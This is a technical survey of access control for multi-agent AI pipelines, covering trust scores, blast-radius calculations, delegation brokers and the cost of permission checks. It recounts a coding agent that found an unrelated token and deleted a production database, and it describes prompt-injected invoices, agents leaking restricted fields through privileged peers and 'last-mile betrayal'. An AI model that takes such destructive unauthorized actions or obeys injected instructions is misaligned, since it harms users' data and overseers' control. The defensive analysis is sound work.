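| DeepSeek | Splitting secrets | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
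| DeepSeek | Guardian agent | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Qwen | None | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| GPT | None | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | Splitting secrets | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | Guardian agent | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Without a defense, every model disclosed more as trust increased. Compared with default trust, telling DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT to be suspicious reduced disclosure more than telling them to be trusting increased it. For Llama, the smallest model, the instruction to be trusting had the larger effect.

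The toolkit mattered about as much as the level of trust. At low trust, DeepSeek's rate was 0.12 with AgentScope but 0.38 with another toolkit, AutoGen. The 0.26 gap equals the average increase from low to high trust across the three toolkits tested. In individual scenarios, the rate could also fall as trust rose. When an employee pretended to pass on an order from the boss, for example, DeepSeek's rate with AutoGen fell from 0.80 at low trust to 0.40 at high trust.

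One defense splits a secret among several agents, so that a requester needs pieces from more than one. This lowered disclosure at high trust but raised it at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to extra messages about the pieces, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure. The other defense is a guardian agent that checks each reply against a policy and can shorten or block it. It worked about as well as splitting at high trust. At low trust, it raised disclosure less than splitting did for Llama and not at all for DeepSeek. At default trust, both defenses slightly raised Llama's disclosure rate. Both also add turns and waiting time, which the researchers mention but don't measure. They recommend using the two defenses together but tested them only separately.

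### Did trust make the agents more successful?

The study doesn't show that trust improves cooperation, which is one half of the paradox in its title. The other half is that trust increases exposure. The paper gives values of 0.22, 0.05 and 0.71 for Llama's task success, but these are the same as Llama's over-exposure rates, and the chart it cites as evidence is the over-exposure chart. The paper also gives no separate figures to support its claim that the defenses barely affect task success.

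Trust may still have helped, since a manager in the fire scenario who refuses to share the code can't get help saving the gold. But sharing the code would also count as over-exposure, so the experiment would need to measure separately whether the gold was saved.

The study also differs from a real pipeline. The researchers turned off tools, network access and memory, so no agent could use a code it obtained. They measured what agents disclosed and never changed any agent's permissions. "Authorization drift", their second measure, is just the variance of the over-exposure rate across trust levels. The models are now old, and there appears to be no published replication with newer ones. Even so, *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, an October 2026 paper discussed below, repeats the success claim as an established finding.

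Suresh and Gao provide better evidence on permissions, comparing agents with and without AgentCap's limits. As on AgentDojo, agents with the limits completed slightly fewer clean tasks on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, losing two of 51 with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5.4. Removing the limits would recover those tasks but raise the success rate of attacks on InjecAgent from 8.63% to 23.24% with GPT-4o and from zero to 11.95% with GPT-5.4.

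The comparison is rough because AgentCap does more than narrow permissions, but it measures completed tasks and successful attacks separately. It suggests that broader permissions let agents complete slightly more tasks but increase successful attacks by a larger amount, at least when attacks are as common as in these benchmarks. In a pipeline where attacks are rare, the extra completed tasks could matter more often.

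### Permissions that follow a running score

A trust score lets permissions change with an agent's behavior. AgentCap gives each agent a score *t* between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. After a normal outcome, the new score is

*t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)*

and after an anomaly, it is

*t′ = 0.7t*

An anomaly is a refused request or a completed call that the surrounding software marks as abnormal. Three anomalies in a row reduce the agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. After the second anomaly, the agent loses permission to change anything. After the third, it loses all its permissions and is confined to a sandbox. Updating the score takes about a microsecond, which adds practically no delay.

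Recovery is much slower. In AgentCap's banking example, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so a new agent that has one anomaly can no longer make payments. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. To return from 0.56 to 0.8, the agent has to shrink that gap from 0.44 to 0.20, which takes 79 normal outcomes in a row (0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.199).

This is harsh on an honest agent whose calls are wrongly refused. If one call in every 50 is wrongly refused, evenly spaced, the agent's score never gets back to 0.8. An outsider could also exploit the rule. If an injected invoice causes a new agent to make three forbidden requests, AgentCap blocks all three and then shuts the agent down, which protects the payments but stops the user's reconciliation.

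Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and the agent ended up in the sandbox after one to ten anomalies. Each trial included one legitimate request, which AgentCap always allowed. One request per trial is too few to determine how often honest agents would lose permissions over weeks of work.

A rule that cuts an agent's authority only when its score drops sharply can miss a slow decline. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule in a simulation with no real agents. The rule cut authority at once when the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step. After a sudden fall, the agent held more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the next 20 steps. When a decline of the same size was spread over ten steps, no single drop was large enough to trigger a cut, and the average rose to 18.2 steps. A policy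 that compared the score with fixed limits took about ten steps to remove the excess authority in both cases. AgentCap also uses fixed limits, so a slow decline will eventually take permissions away.

Scores are also hard to pass between companies. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) consider an agent that sends another company's agent a score for how well an action matches the user's wishes. The receiver can accept the score without knowing the reasons for it, try to work it out again without the original conversation, or ask for that conversation, which would expose private data. They argue that a bare score is worse than no score if the receiver takes it at face value. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but a signed scope does differ from a score, because the receiver can compare the scope's limits with the call.

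### When the weakest kind of trust sets the limit

A single trust score can hide a serious weakness, for example when an agent is cooperative but gets its facts wrong. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores five things separately: whether the agent's claims are reliable, whether it behaves well, whether it keeps to its role, how it deals with others and whether it follows the organization's rules.

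Each score comes from a running count of passed and failed checks, in which old results gradually fade and each failure counts ω times. If an agent passes a fraction ρ of the checks, the score settles near

*T\* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))*

With ρ = 0.9 and ω = 3, the score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. This is lower than the agent's 90% pass rate because each failure counts three times. If the agent passes only 30% of its checks, the score falls to about 0.13.

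Some kinds of trust depend on others. If good behavior depends fully on reliable claims, a behavior score of 0.8 and a reliability score of 0.13 give a usable behavior score of 0.8 × 0.13, or about 0.10. The controller then combines the usable scores into one that stays close to the lowest. It grants a permission only if this combined score and any individual scores the permission requires are high enough. It repeats the calculation at every step and withdraws the permission if a score has fallen too far.

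Nipu and colleagues tested this in a simulation. Their agent was reliable for 80 steps, then began making confident false claims while still behaving agreeably. A controller based only on behavior would have let the agent keep a high-risk permission. Their controller withdrew the permission after an average of 3.1 steps.

That speed may depend on a strict cutoff. The controller withdrew the permission when the combined score fell below 0.55. Under the paper's update rule, the reliability score would take roughly 10 to 14 steps to fall from 0.75 to 0.55. Withdrawal after about three steps therefore suggests that the combined score was already close to the cutoff before anything went wrong. An honest agent might then lose the permission after a few unlucky checks, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

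The paper also proves that an agent can't keep high-risk permissions by behaving agreeably while another essential kind of trust collapses, assuming some check detects the collapse. For example, a hijacked retrieval agent might report every invoice total correctly while requesting other customers' records. Its claims would pass any checks, so only a check on its role or requests could lower the score.

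### Can an agent earn broader permissions?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents should be able to earn more authority. A new agent would face spending caps and mandatory supervision, while an agent with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. This concentrates checking on the agents that seem to need it most. It also gives the companies that run agents a reason to protect their reputations, since a damaged one would lose them future work. But Tomašev and colleagues would give standing permissions only for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate.

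*In Trust We Survive* (2026) offers some support from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where a player gains in the short run by betraying a cooperative partner, but both players do better by cooperating. A player with a running trust score lost some rounds to opponents that cooperated at first and betrayed later, then cooperated less and avoided lasting exploitation. Its strategy had the highest overall success rate of those tested.

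In that game, however, a betrayal does only one round's damage. New permissions can let an agent misuse far more in one transaction than it handled in all its earlier ones. For example, an agent might earn permission to make a $1 million payment by making 1,000 honest payments of $10. Its record would cover $10,000, one-hundredth of what it could now misdirect at once. The threat of losing its reputation deters an agent, or the company behind it, only if future trust is worth more than the one-time gain, and each new permission increases that gain.

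*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) calls this weakness "value imbalance", and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the strategy "last-mile betrayal". Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Trust scores may not reveal a betrayal in advance. In *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025), simulated devices behaved honestly for 25 rounds before attacking together, and the defenses detected nothing beforehand. After the attack began, the defenses scored only 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect. These devices weren't language-model agents, so the result shows only that the strategy can defeat some trust systems.

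It is unclear how often a language-model agent would plan such a betrayal. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models did behave deceptively. But prompt injection can produce the same pattern without any planning. The agent does honest work until it reads an invoice containing an attacker's instructions, and attackers have good reason to target the agent that has earned the most permissions.

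*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) limits this problem by setting an agent's trust level separately for each skill. The four levels allow an agent to draft actions only, act after a person approves, act while a person checks a sample, or act freely with a later audit. A sales agent could therefore assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. Legal commitments and large refunds still need a separate check, however good the agent's record is elsewhere, and no agent can edit its own trust level. The design does not specify how successes and failures should change the trust level for a skill.

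## How much damage can one over-privileged agent do to the whole pipeline?

An agent's blast radius is everything a hijacker could reach or damage through it, plus anything the agent could damage by mistake. It includes what the agent's own permissions allow and what other agents will do when it asks them. A team that looks only at the agent's own permissions can underestimate the possible damage by a factor of thousands.

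### How to work it out

Let *P(a)* be the actions that agent *a* can carry out itself, and *W(a, b)* the actions that agent *b* will carry out when *a* asks. The blast radius of *a* is

*B(a) = P(a) ∪ [B(b) ∩ W(a, b)] ∪ …*

with one bracket for each agent that *a* can ask. The sign ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what they share. The bracket contains *B(b)* rather than *P(b)* because *b* may pass the request to a third agent. In practice, a team can start with *a*'s own permissions, add what its neighbors would do for it, then what their neighbors would do, and stop when a round adds nothing new.

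Suppose the payments database in the invoice example holds two kinds of record, invoices and payments, for 500 organizations over 36 months. A program can read, change or delete each organization's records of each kind for each month, which makes 500 × 36 × 2 × 3 = 108,000 possible actions.

With narrow grants, the retrieval agent can perform two actions: reading one organization's invoices for last month and reading its payments for the same month. The assistant can read both kinds of record for that organization in any month, a total of 72 actions, and can also send email. The retrieval agent doesn't hold the assistant's token, but it sends the assistant a report. If the retrieval agent has read a dishonest supplier's invoice, that report may contain the supplier's instructions. If the assistant obeys them, the retrieval agent's blast radius grows from two actions to 72, and the assistant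 can email the records to the supplier.

Now suppose the team gives the assistant administrator rights so that no job stalls on a refusal.

| Arrangement | Actions the retrieval agent can perform itself | Database actions in its blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow grants, and the assistant ignores instructions in the report | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow grants, and the assistant obeys them | 2 | 72 |
| The assistant is an administrator and obeys them | 2 | 108,000 |
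| The assistant is an administrator, but rules outside the model hold it to the retrieval agent's permissions when it acts on that agent's behalf | 2 | 2 |

In the third arrangement, narrowing the retrieval agent's permissions further would not reduce the number of actions it can reach. It could lose both of its database permissions and still reach all 108,000 actions through the assistant. An agent's reach depends on the broadest permissions it can use by asking other agents, so the team has to narrow those permissions or restrict what the agent holding them does for others.

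The fourth arrangement is easier to build for open requests than for hidden ones. When the retrieval agent formally delegates a task, software can attach that agent's permissions to the request. But when the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a report, the software has to detect that the resulting action came from the report rather than the user.

If every agent in a group will help every other, each can do as much damage as any other. This can happen by default. According to the security vendor AppOmni, agents deployed to the same channel on ServiceNow's Now Assist platform can find and call one another, so a harmless agent can bring in more powerful ones.

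### When a weaker agent asks a stronger one

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a basic pattern in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to do the job, and the second agent treats the request as properly authorized. This is the confused deputy problem with a language model as the deputy. In a variant, the first agent launches a new agent with the missing permission and gives it the job.

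Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often restricted information leaks through a more privileged agent in simulated office work. A low-privilege assistant served a requester who was entitled to see only certain fields of a record. The assistant could ask a specialist agent that had access to the restricted fields. Restricted information reached the requester in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could ask what the requester was allowed to see, but it didn't do so in any run.

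The researchers tested ten models in nine runs each. One model disclosed restricted information in a single run, while four did so in all nine. In the 30 runs that used personnel records, employees' pay never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21. The models seem to have protected the most obviously private field and overlooked others under the same restriction. The assistant rarely blocked the specialist's disclosures, passing on 70 of 73.

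Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the requester's verified permissions traveled with the delegated request. In 20 new runs with one model setup, the requester got an answer every time and never received restricted information. With only 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, though that is far below the original 78%. The agents in these experiments took steps that each looked reasonable. A hijacked agent that chose its requests deliberately might do more damage.

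*Conflux* (2026) defines privilege escalation in a way that covers both cases. An action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacks permission for it at the moment the agent acts. When the supplier's hidden text makes the assistant read every customer's payments, the assistant has permission but the supplier doesn't, so the action counts as an escalation.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for the invoice job. An honest supplier's invoice also influences which payments the agent looks up, and that supplier has no right to read them either. *Conflux* describes a related problem, in which an agent that reads an outsider's input before acting can be blocked from an action the user is entitled to, though it could have completed the action by acting first. The definition is therefore most useful for deciding which influences to allow. For delegation, the paper requires each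 grant to be explicit, recorded and no wider than the giver's own authority.

### What common frameworks do by default

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask what happens when an attacker completely controls a model's output. They consider four attacks: misusing an agent's legitimate authority, stealing and reusing a token, gaining extra permissions through injected text, and taking over a sub-agent whose permissions are too broad. They list eight protections, including narrowing permissions at every delegation, tokens that only one program can use, quick revocation, and checks outside the model.

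They examined LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, by running a scripted agent. For two other toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the authorization rules in the July 2026 specification.

None of the three toolkits provided any of the eight protections by default. If a hijacked agent makes a call outside its task, the toolkit runs it unless the developer has added a check. None of the toolkits is presented as an authorization system, so this is a missing feature rather than a bug. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite an independent audit that found a similar gap in LangChain and LangGraph.

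MCP does better because its tokens are short-lived and tied to one server, but it has the delegation gap that Olivier described. The paper's details on MCP call for some caution because one table lists partial support for revocation and key replacement, while another lists none.

A good specification also helps only if people use it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered their tools without authentication.

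### A broker between agents and tools

The proposed remedy in *Delegation Without Trust* is a broker, a program that issues tokens and stands between the agents and their tools. It works like this:

1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker.
2. The user's grant becomes a token that records what the user has allowed.
3. When an agent delegates, the broker issues a new short-lived token. The token covers only the sub-task, and only the receiving agent can use it.
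4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which verifies the token, applies its limits and logs the chain of delegations.
5. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it.

The researchers generated 2,000 random delegations in an artificial system with 8,100 possible actions. When all agents shared one broad credential, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions every time. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5 actions.

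Both numbers follow largely from the setup. The broad credential covered every action in the system by definition, so its figure is the total number of actions. The broker allowed exactly the delegated sub-task, so 1.5 is the average size of a sub-task. The figures would have been 81,000 and 30 if the system had contained 81,000 actions and each sub-task had needed 30. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the gap depends on these choices. They put more weight on the fact that a broad credential's reach grows with the system, while the narrowed reach stays the same.

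In the experiment, the code enforced its rule in 2,000 varied cases. The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. One further attack succeeded, as the researchers expected. Someone who could impersonate a stolen token's rightful holder could use the token.

In a real pipeline, a stronger agent might act at the sub-agent's request, but the simulation counts only what the sub-agent's own token allows. The simulation also didn't require anyone to decide how much access a real task needs. The retrieval agent's job is easy to describe as one organization and one month, but a coding agent asked to "fix the failing tests" may need files that nobody can list beforehand.

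The broker took 2.6 microseconds to check a call and 5.4 to issue a narrower token, on a laptop with no network in between. It signs tokens with a secret that only it holds, so a tool can't verify them itself the way it could with AIP's public keys. Every call therefore also waits for a trip to the broker.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code or tested it with a live model.

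### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to each customer's other systems. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took those tokens.

From 8 to 18 August, the thief used them to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

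One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact the company. The thief used the chat agent's credential to list the kinds of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and, on 17 August, to copy the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The text contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

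The thief stole the chat agent's credential without having to fool the agent, and could read whatever that credential's permissions allowed. Drift's stolen email tokens had narrower permissions, which let the thief read mail only in Google Workspace accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not in the rest of the company's accounts. Larsen and colleagues describe the number of mail accounts affected as very small.

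The thief also tried a stolen token on the identity company Okta and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits a rule that its Salesforce account accepts connections only from approved internet addresses. The company's security chief told CyberScoop about the attempts. CyberScoop explains that many companies don't set up such rules because the work is manual and needs information from every supplier. Okta also recommends tokens that work only for the program that requested them, which its own products support.

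### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. A coding agent deleted the company's live production database on 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database). The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent looked for another token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

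Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could delete data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers had no booking records for some of the people arriving to collect cars. Staff rebuilt what they could from payments, calendars and emails. Crane also published the agent's written explanation of which rules it had broken, but a model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action.

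Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest access Railway offers, covering everything in the account. Abdelwahab also reports that Railway later recovered all the data. The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than Crane feared while writing, though the disruption had already happened.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, and admits that the setup process made the right choice unclear. But a token for managing the production environment's domains would need access to that environment, so a limit by environment might not have protected its database. It also needed a limit by operation.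 Railway offers detailed permissions for outside applications that act for a user, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token restricted to domain changes.

The action itself also lacked a check. Railway's website already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours so that the user could undo it, but a deletion sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to deletions sent by programs.

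### Amazon and the Kiro agent

The remaining incident is less certain. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and re-create an environment, causing an outage in December 2025, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and reported that the outage lasted 13 hours.

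Amazon confirms a disruption but attributes it to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), not to AI. Amazon says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for viewing cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Kiro requests authorization before acting unless users change that setting.

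Broad permissions and an agent's bad decision could both have contributed, so Amazon's explanation doesn't rule out the newspaper's. In its statement, Amazon never directly addresses whether Kiro made the change. Amazon also hasn't published the role's exact permissions, so this incident is weak evidence about how large the blast radius was.

The permissions needed in the first two rows below are inferred from the jobs the credentials were for.

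| Incident | Permission held | Permission needed | Check that would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift at Cloudflare | Listing record types and exporting the text of support cases | Probably recording a visitor's details and message | A limit on bulk exports, or on the addresses that could use the token |
| PocketOS | Everything in its Railway account | Adding and removing domains | A limit to domain operations |
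| Amazon's Cost Explorer | A misconfigured role, details unpublished | Unpublished | Perhaps another engineer's approval, which Amazon now requires for production access |

The incidents also left very different amounts of time to revoke access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that withdrawing a permission should interrupt a running task. At Cloudflare, the thief first logged in five days before the main export, so prompt detection and revocation could have prevented the export. Salesloft disabled the tokens three days after it. At PocketOS, nobody could have revoked access within nine seconds, so only a check before the deletion would have helped.

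### Damage that narrow permissions still allow

Narrowing an agent's permissions to its task does not prevent harm that those permissions still allow. A support agent that has to read customers' cases needs much of the access that the thief in the Drift breach used. Limiting how many cases the agent can export at once would help, since an agent answering one visitor has no reason to export them all, but a patient thief could stay below the limit.

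An agent that can read credentials can also gain the permissions they carry. The 104 tokens in Cloudflare's cases gave access to customers' Cloudflare accounts, but that access would not have appeared in a list of the chat agent's permissions. Larsen and colleagues believe that the thief was mainly after such credentials. At PocketOS, the agent could delete the database because it could read one file. *P(a)* should therefore include the permissions of every credential that the agent can find.

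Several small permissions can combine into a large one. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, five customer service agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit. Company policy capped the total for each customer at $40 per quarter. The agents exceeded this shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, though each payment could be within the limit of the agent that made it. Under pressure to perform well, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often.

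Giving each agent a smaller limit keeps total spending under the cap only if the number of agents and payments is also limited. With five agents and a $40 cap, each could pay $8 if it paid only once per quarter. If one agent could make several payments, or the company added a sixth agent, the total could exceed the cap again. The reliable check is to compare every payment against a running total for all agents before allowing it, which AIP's spending limits don't do.

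Agents can also depend on the same underlying system. Salesloft kept the tokens for many Drift customers in one environment, so a single intrusion exposed them together, no matter how carefully each company might have chosen its permissions. The proposed broker concentrates risk in a similar way, because anyone who stole its signing secret could create tokens for all 8,100 actions, however narrow the genuine tokens were. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that nobody compromises the broker or the identity service.

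Backups have the same weakness if they share storage with the data they protect. Crane reports that PocketOS's regular backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made those backups appear unavailable, but Railway also kept disaster backups at another site that the agent's token could not access.

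## Where should a team check, and where can it skip?

Whether a check is worth having depends on how long it delays the job, how far a hijacker could get without it and how much work its rules need. The table compares four placements for the invoice pipeline. As earlier, it assumes that a local check takes 0.2 ms, a remote check takes 40 ms and a check by a person takes 20 seconds. Where a delay is a range, the low end is for a job with one request per link and the high end is for a job that fetches fifty invoices one at a time.

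| Placement | Added delay | Database actions a hijacked retrieval agent could reach | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance only | 40 ms remote | Up to 108,000 | One set of rules |
| Every link | 0.8–20 ms local, 160 ms–4.1 s remote | 2 | Rules at four links, with updates whenever the pipeline changes |
| Only where an action takes effect | 40 ms–2 s remote | 2 if the query carries the full chain of authority, otherwise up to 108,000 | Detailed rules at each data store, and a way to pass the chain along |
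| Cheap checks everywhere, slow review for dangerous actions | 0.8–20 ms local, plus 20 s per dangerous action | 2 | Rules at four links, a list of dangerous actions and people to review them |

The figure of 2 depends on narrow grants and on the assistant ignoring instructions hidden in the retrieval agent's report. If the assistant obeys them, the figure can rise to 72, as in the earlier example.

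### What each placement suits

A team can check permissions only at the entrance to a pipeline if every user is already allowed to do anything its agents can do, as when the agents answer questions from public documentation. Someone who hijacked an agent could still falsify the answers but would gain no new access.

Checking permissions only at the entrance fails when a component behind it has more power than the user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical support system that grants broad access at start-up. An intruder takes over its scheduling component. The agent still relies on the old approvals, so the intruder can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

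Checks at every link make the most sense when different teams or companies run the links, because none of them can be sure what the others check. An early refusal also saves work, since no model runs for ten seconds on a job that the last link would have rejected. A second check can also catch what the first one misses. If two independent checks each miss 5% of bad requests, both miss 0.25%. But one team often writes both sets of rules and makes the same mistake in each, so more bad requests get through than that figure suggests.

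The argument for checking permissions only where an action takes effect is that text does nothing by itself. When the retrieval agent sends the assistant a report, no record changes. If the assistant later acts on the report, the database can check that action against the permissions of the user, the assistant and the retrieval agent. A scope check on the report would add delay and block only what the final check would block anyway.

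A team can skip checking a message and check a later action instead only if the receiver is allowed to read everything in the message. In the office experiments by Ma and colleagues, performance ratings leaked in ordinary messages between agents, and there was no later action to check. When a link passes information to a party with fewer permissions, the handover itself is the action to check.

The chain must also include everyone who influenced the action, but a delegation token usually names only those who formally passed the task on. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that an agent may treat another agent's output as instructions. If the assistant follows a line in the report that came from a supplier's invoice, its token still names only the user and the assistant, so the pipeline has to record the invoice as the source separately. The database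 then has to use this record, although receivers should consider only the current actor under the token-exchange standard.

A team can skip the scope check between two agents that may read the same material, as long as the text passed between them carries a trustworthy label of its origin. Without the label, the team should at least limit what the receiving agent can do after reading the text.

Quick checks on most actions, with slow review for the dangerous ones, work best when dangerous actions are rare and easy to list, such as payments, deletions and changes to bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. It suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Combining quick checks with slow review is probably the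 best default for a pipeline that can change anything important, mainly because of the drawbacks of other kinds of review.

### When does a check pay for itself?

A check pays for itself when the damage it prevents is worth more, on average, than the check costs. Let *C* be its monthly cost, *N* the number of runs per month and *q* the share of compromises it contains. Let *L* be the cost of a compromise with broad scope and *l* the cost with narrow scope. The check breaks even when the chance of a compromise in any one run is

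*p = C / (N × q × (L − l))*

Suppose a company runs the invoice pipeline 100,000 times a month, values an hour of waiting at $60, and expects a compromise to cost $2 million with broad scope or $20,000 with narrow scope. Containing a compromise would then save $1.98 million.

Four remote checks add 160 ms per run, or about 4.4 hours a month, which costs $267. If they contain every compromise, they pay for themselves when more than about 1.3 runs in a billion are compromised, or one every 620 years at this volume.

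Human review at all four links adds 80 seconds per run, or about 2,200 hours a month, which costs $133,000. Even if the reviewers catch every compromise, review breaks even only if compromises occur in at least about 0.7 runs per million, or one every 15 months.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Each row changes only what it describes.

| Check and assumptions | Monthly cost | Breaks even at one compromise every |
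|---|---|---|
| Four remote checks | $267 | 620 years |
| Four remote checks, plus 20 hours of upkeep at $100 an hour | $2,267 | 73 years |
| Four remote checks, plus five minutes lost to a wrong refusal in 1% of runs | $5,267 | 31 years |
| 102 remote checks per run | $6,800 | 24 years |
| Four remote checks, but a broad compromise costs only $50,000 | $267 | 9 years |
| Human review at every link, catching everything | $133,000 | 15 months |
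| Human review at every link, catching 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | $133,000 | 2 months |
| Human review at every link, when other checks already limit the loss to $20,000 | $133,000 | 4.5 days |
| One human approval in 1% of runs, catching everything | $333 | 495 years |

Delay is a small part of the cost of remote checks. If 1% of runs include a wrong refusal, those refusals cost about 19 times as much as the delay. If the pipeline runs overnight and nobody is waiting for it, the delay costs almost nothing, but upkeep costs the same.

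Human review of every link looks much less worthwhile once cheaper checks have cut the possible loss from $2 million to $20,000, because it would then have to prevent a compromise every few days to cover its cost. Reviewing only the dangerous 1% of runs costs about as much as the remote checks. Even if reviewers caught only 13.6% of compromises, this narrower review would break even with one compromise every 67 years. This assumes that a compromise does its damage through actions listed as dangerous, so if the list left out bulk exports, reviewers would miss data theft by that route.

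Nobody knows the true rate of compromise, but one attack in 500 succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on the first attempt in the benchmark described earlier. If attacks succeeded at the same rate here and each success did the full $2 million of damage, four remote checks would save more than they cost if the pipeline faced more than one attack every 15 months. A system that reads mail from strangers seems likely to face attacks more often than that.

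The calculation also treats a loss of $2 million as twice as bad as a loss of $1 million. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $2 million should add checks well before the break-even point.

### How can an agent work quickly without lasting broad access?

A team can spare a trusted agent most of the waiting by giving it only the permissions its current job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using credentials that expire when the job ends and removing extra rights as soon as a sub-task is finished. In the invoice pipeline, each run would start with a new token for one organization and one month. At Authrim's median of 76 ms per exchange, 100,000 such tokens a month would cost about $127 in waiting time.

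Describing the task takes more work, because somebody has to write and maintain a template for each kind of job, and open-ended coding jobs don't fit a template easily. OAuth also has no finished standard for identifying one task across several services, so a job that uses three companies' services may need three separate grants, and the user may have to approve each one.

When a job occasionally needs an extra permission, the agent can get it for a few minutes, which is called a temporary elevation. An agent that holds a payment permission for two minutes a day is without it 99.9% of the time. If a person approves an elevation in 1% of runs, this costs the same $333 a month as in the table. A rule can approve it faster, but only if the rule relies on something a hijacker can't write, such as the user's original request. Otherwise the dishonest supplier can put an instruction to request the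 elevation in the invoice.

Splitting reading from writing removes some of the danger without adding an approval step. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles called Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. In the invoice pipeline, the Reader would open invoices but have no permission to change anything. The Actuator could update records but would never see the invoice text. It would receive only fixed fields from the Reader, such as an invoice number and an amount, so there would be no field for the hidden instruction.

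The NSA gives an example of what can happen when the Reader and Actuator are not split. Users of GitHub's MCP server could give it blanket permission to read and write in both private and public code repositories, so a malicious tool could copy private material into a public one. The split adds almost no delay if the Actuator is an ordinary program, but if it is a second model that takes two seconds, the waiting costs about $3,300 a month. The Reader can still pass on a false bank account number in the correct field, so the Actuator should compare important values with another record.

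A user can also approve a whole plan once instead of approving each step. NIST's *Back to the Future* mentions such "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue, its term for approval fatigue. It works like this:

1. The agent lists the calls it expects to make before it reads any outside material.
2. The user approves the list.
3. An ordinary program compares every later call with the list.
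4. A call that isn't on the list is refused or goes back to the user.

One 20-second approval per run would cost $33,000 a month instead of $133,000. A recurring job such as the monthly reconciliation could reuse one approved plan and cost far less. For work that nobody can plan in advance, the agent would have to keep returning for approval, which would bring back the original delay.

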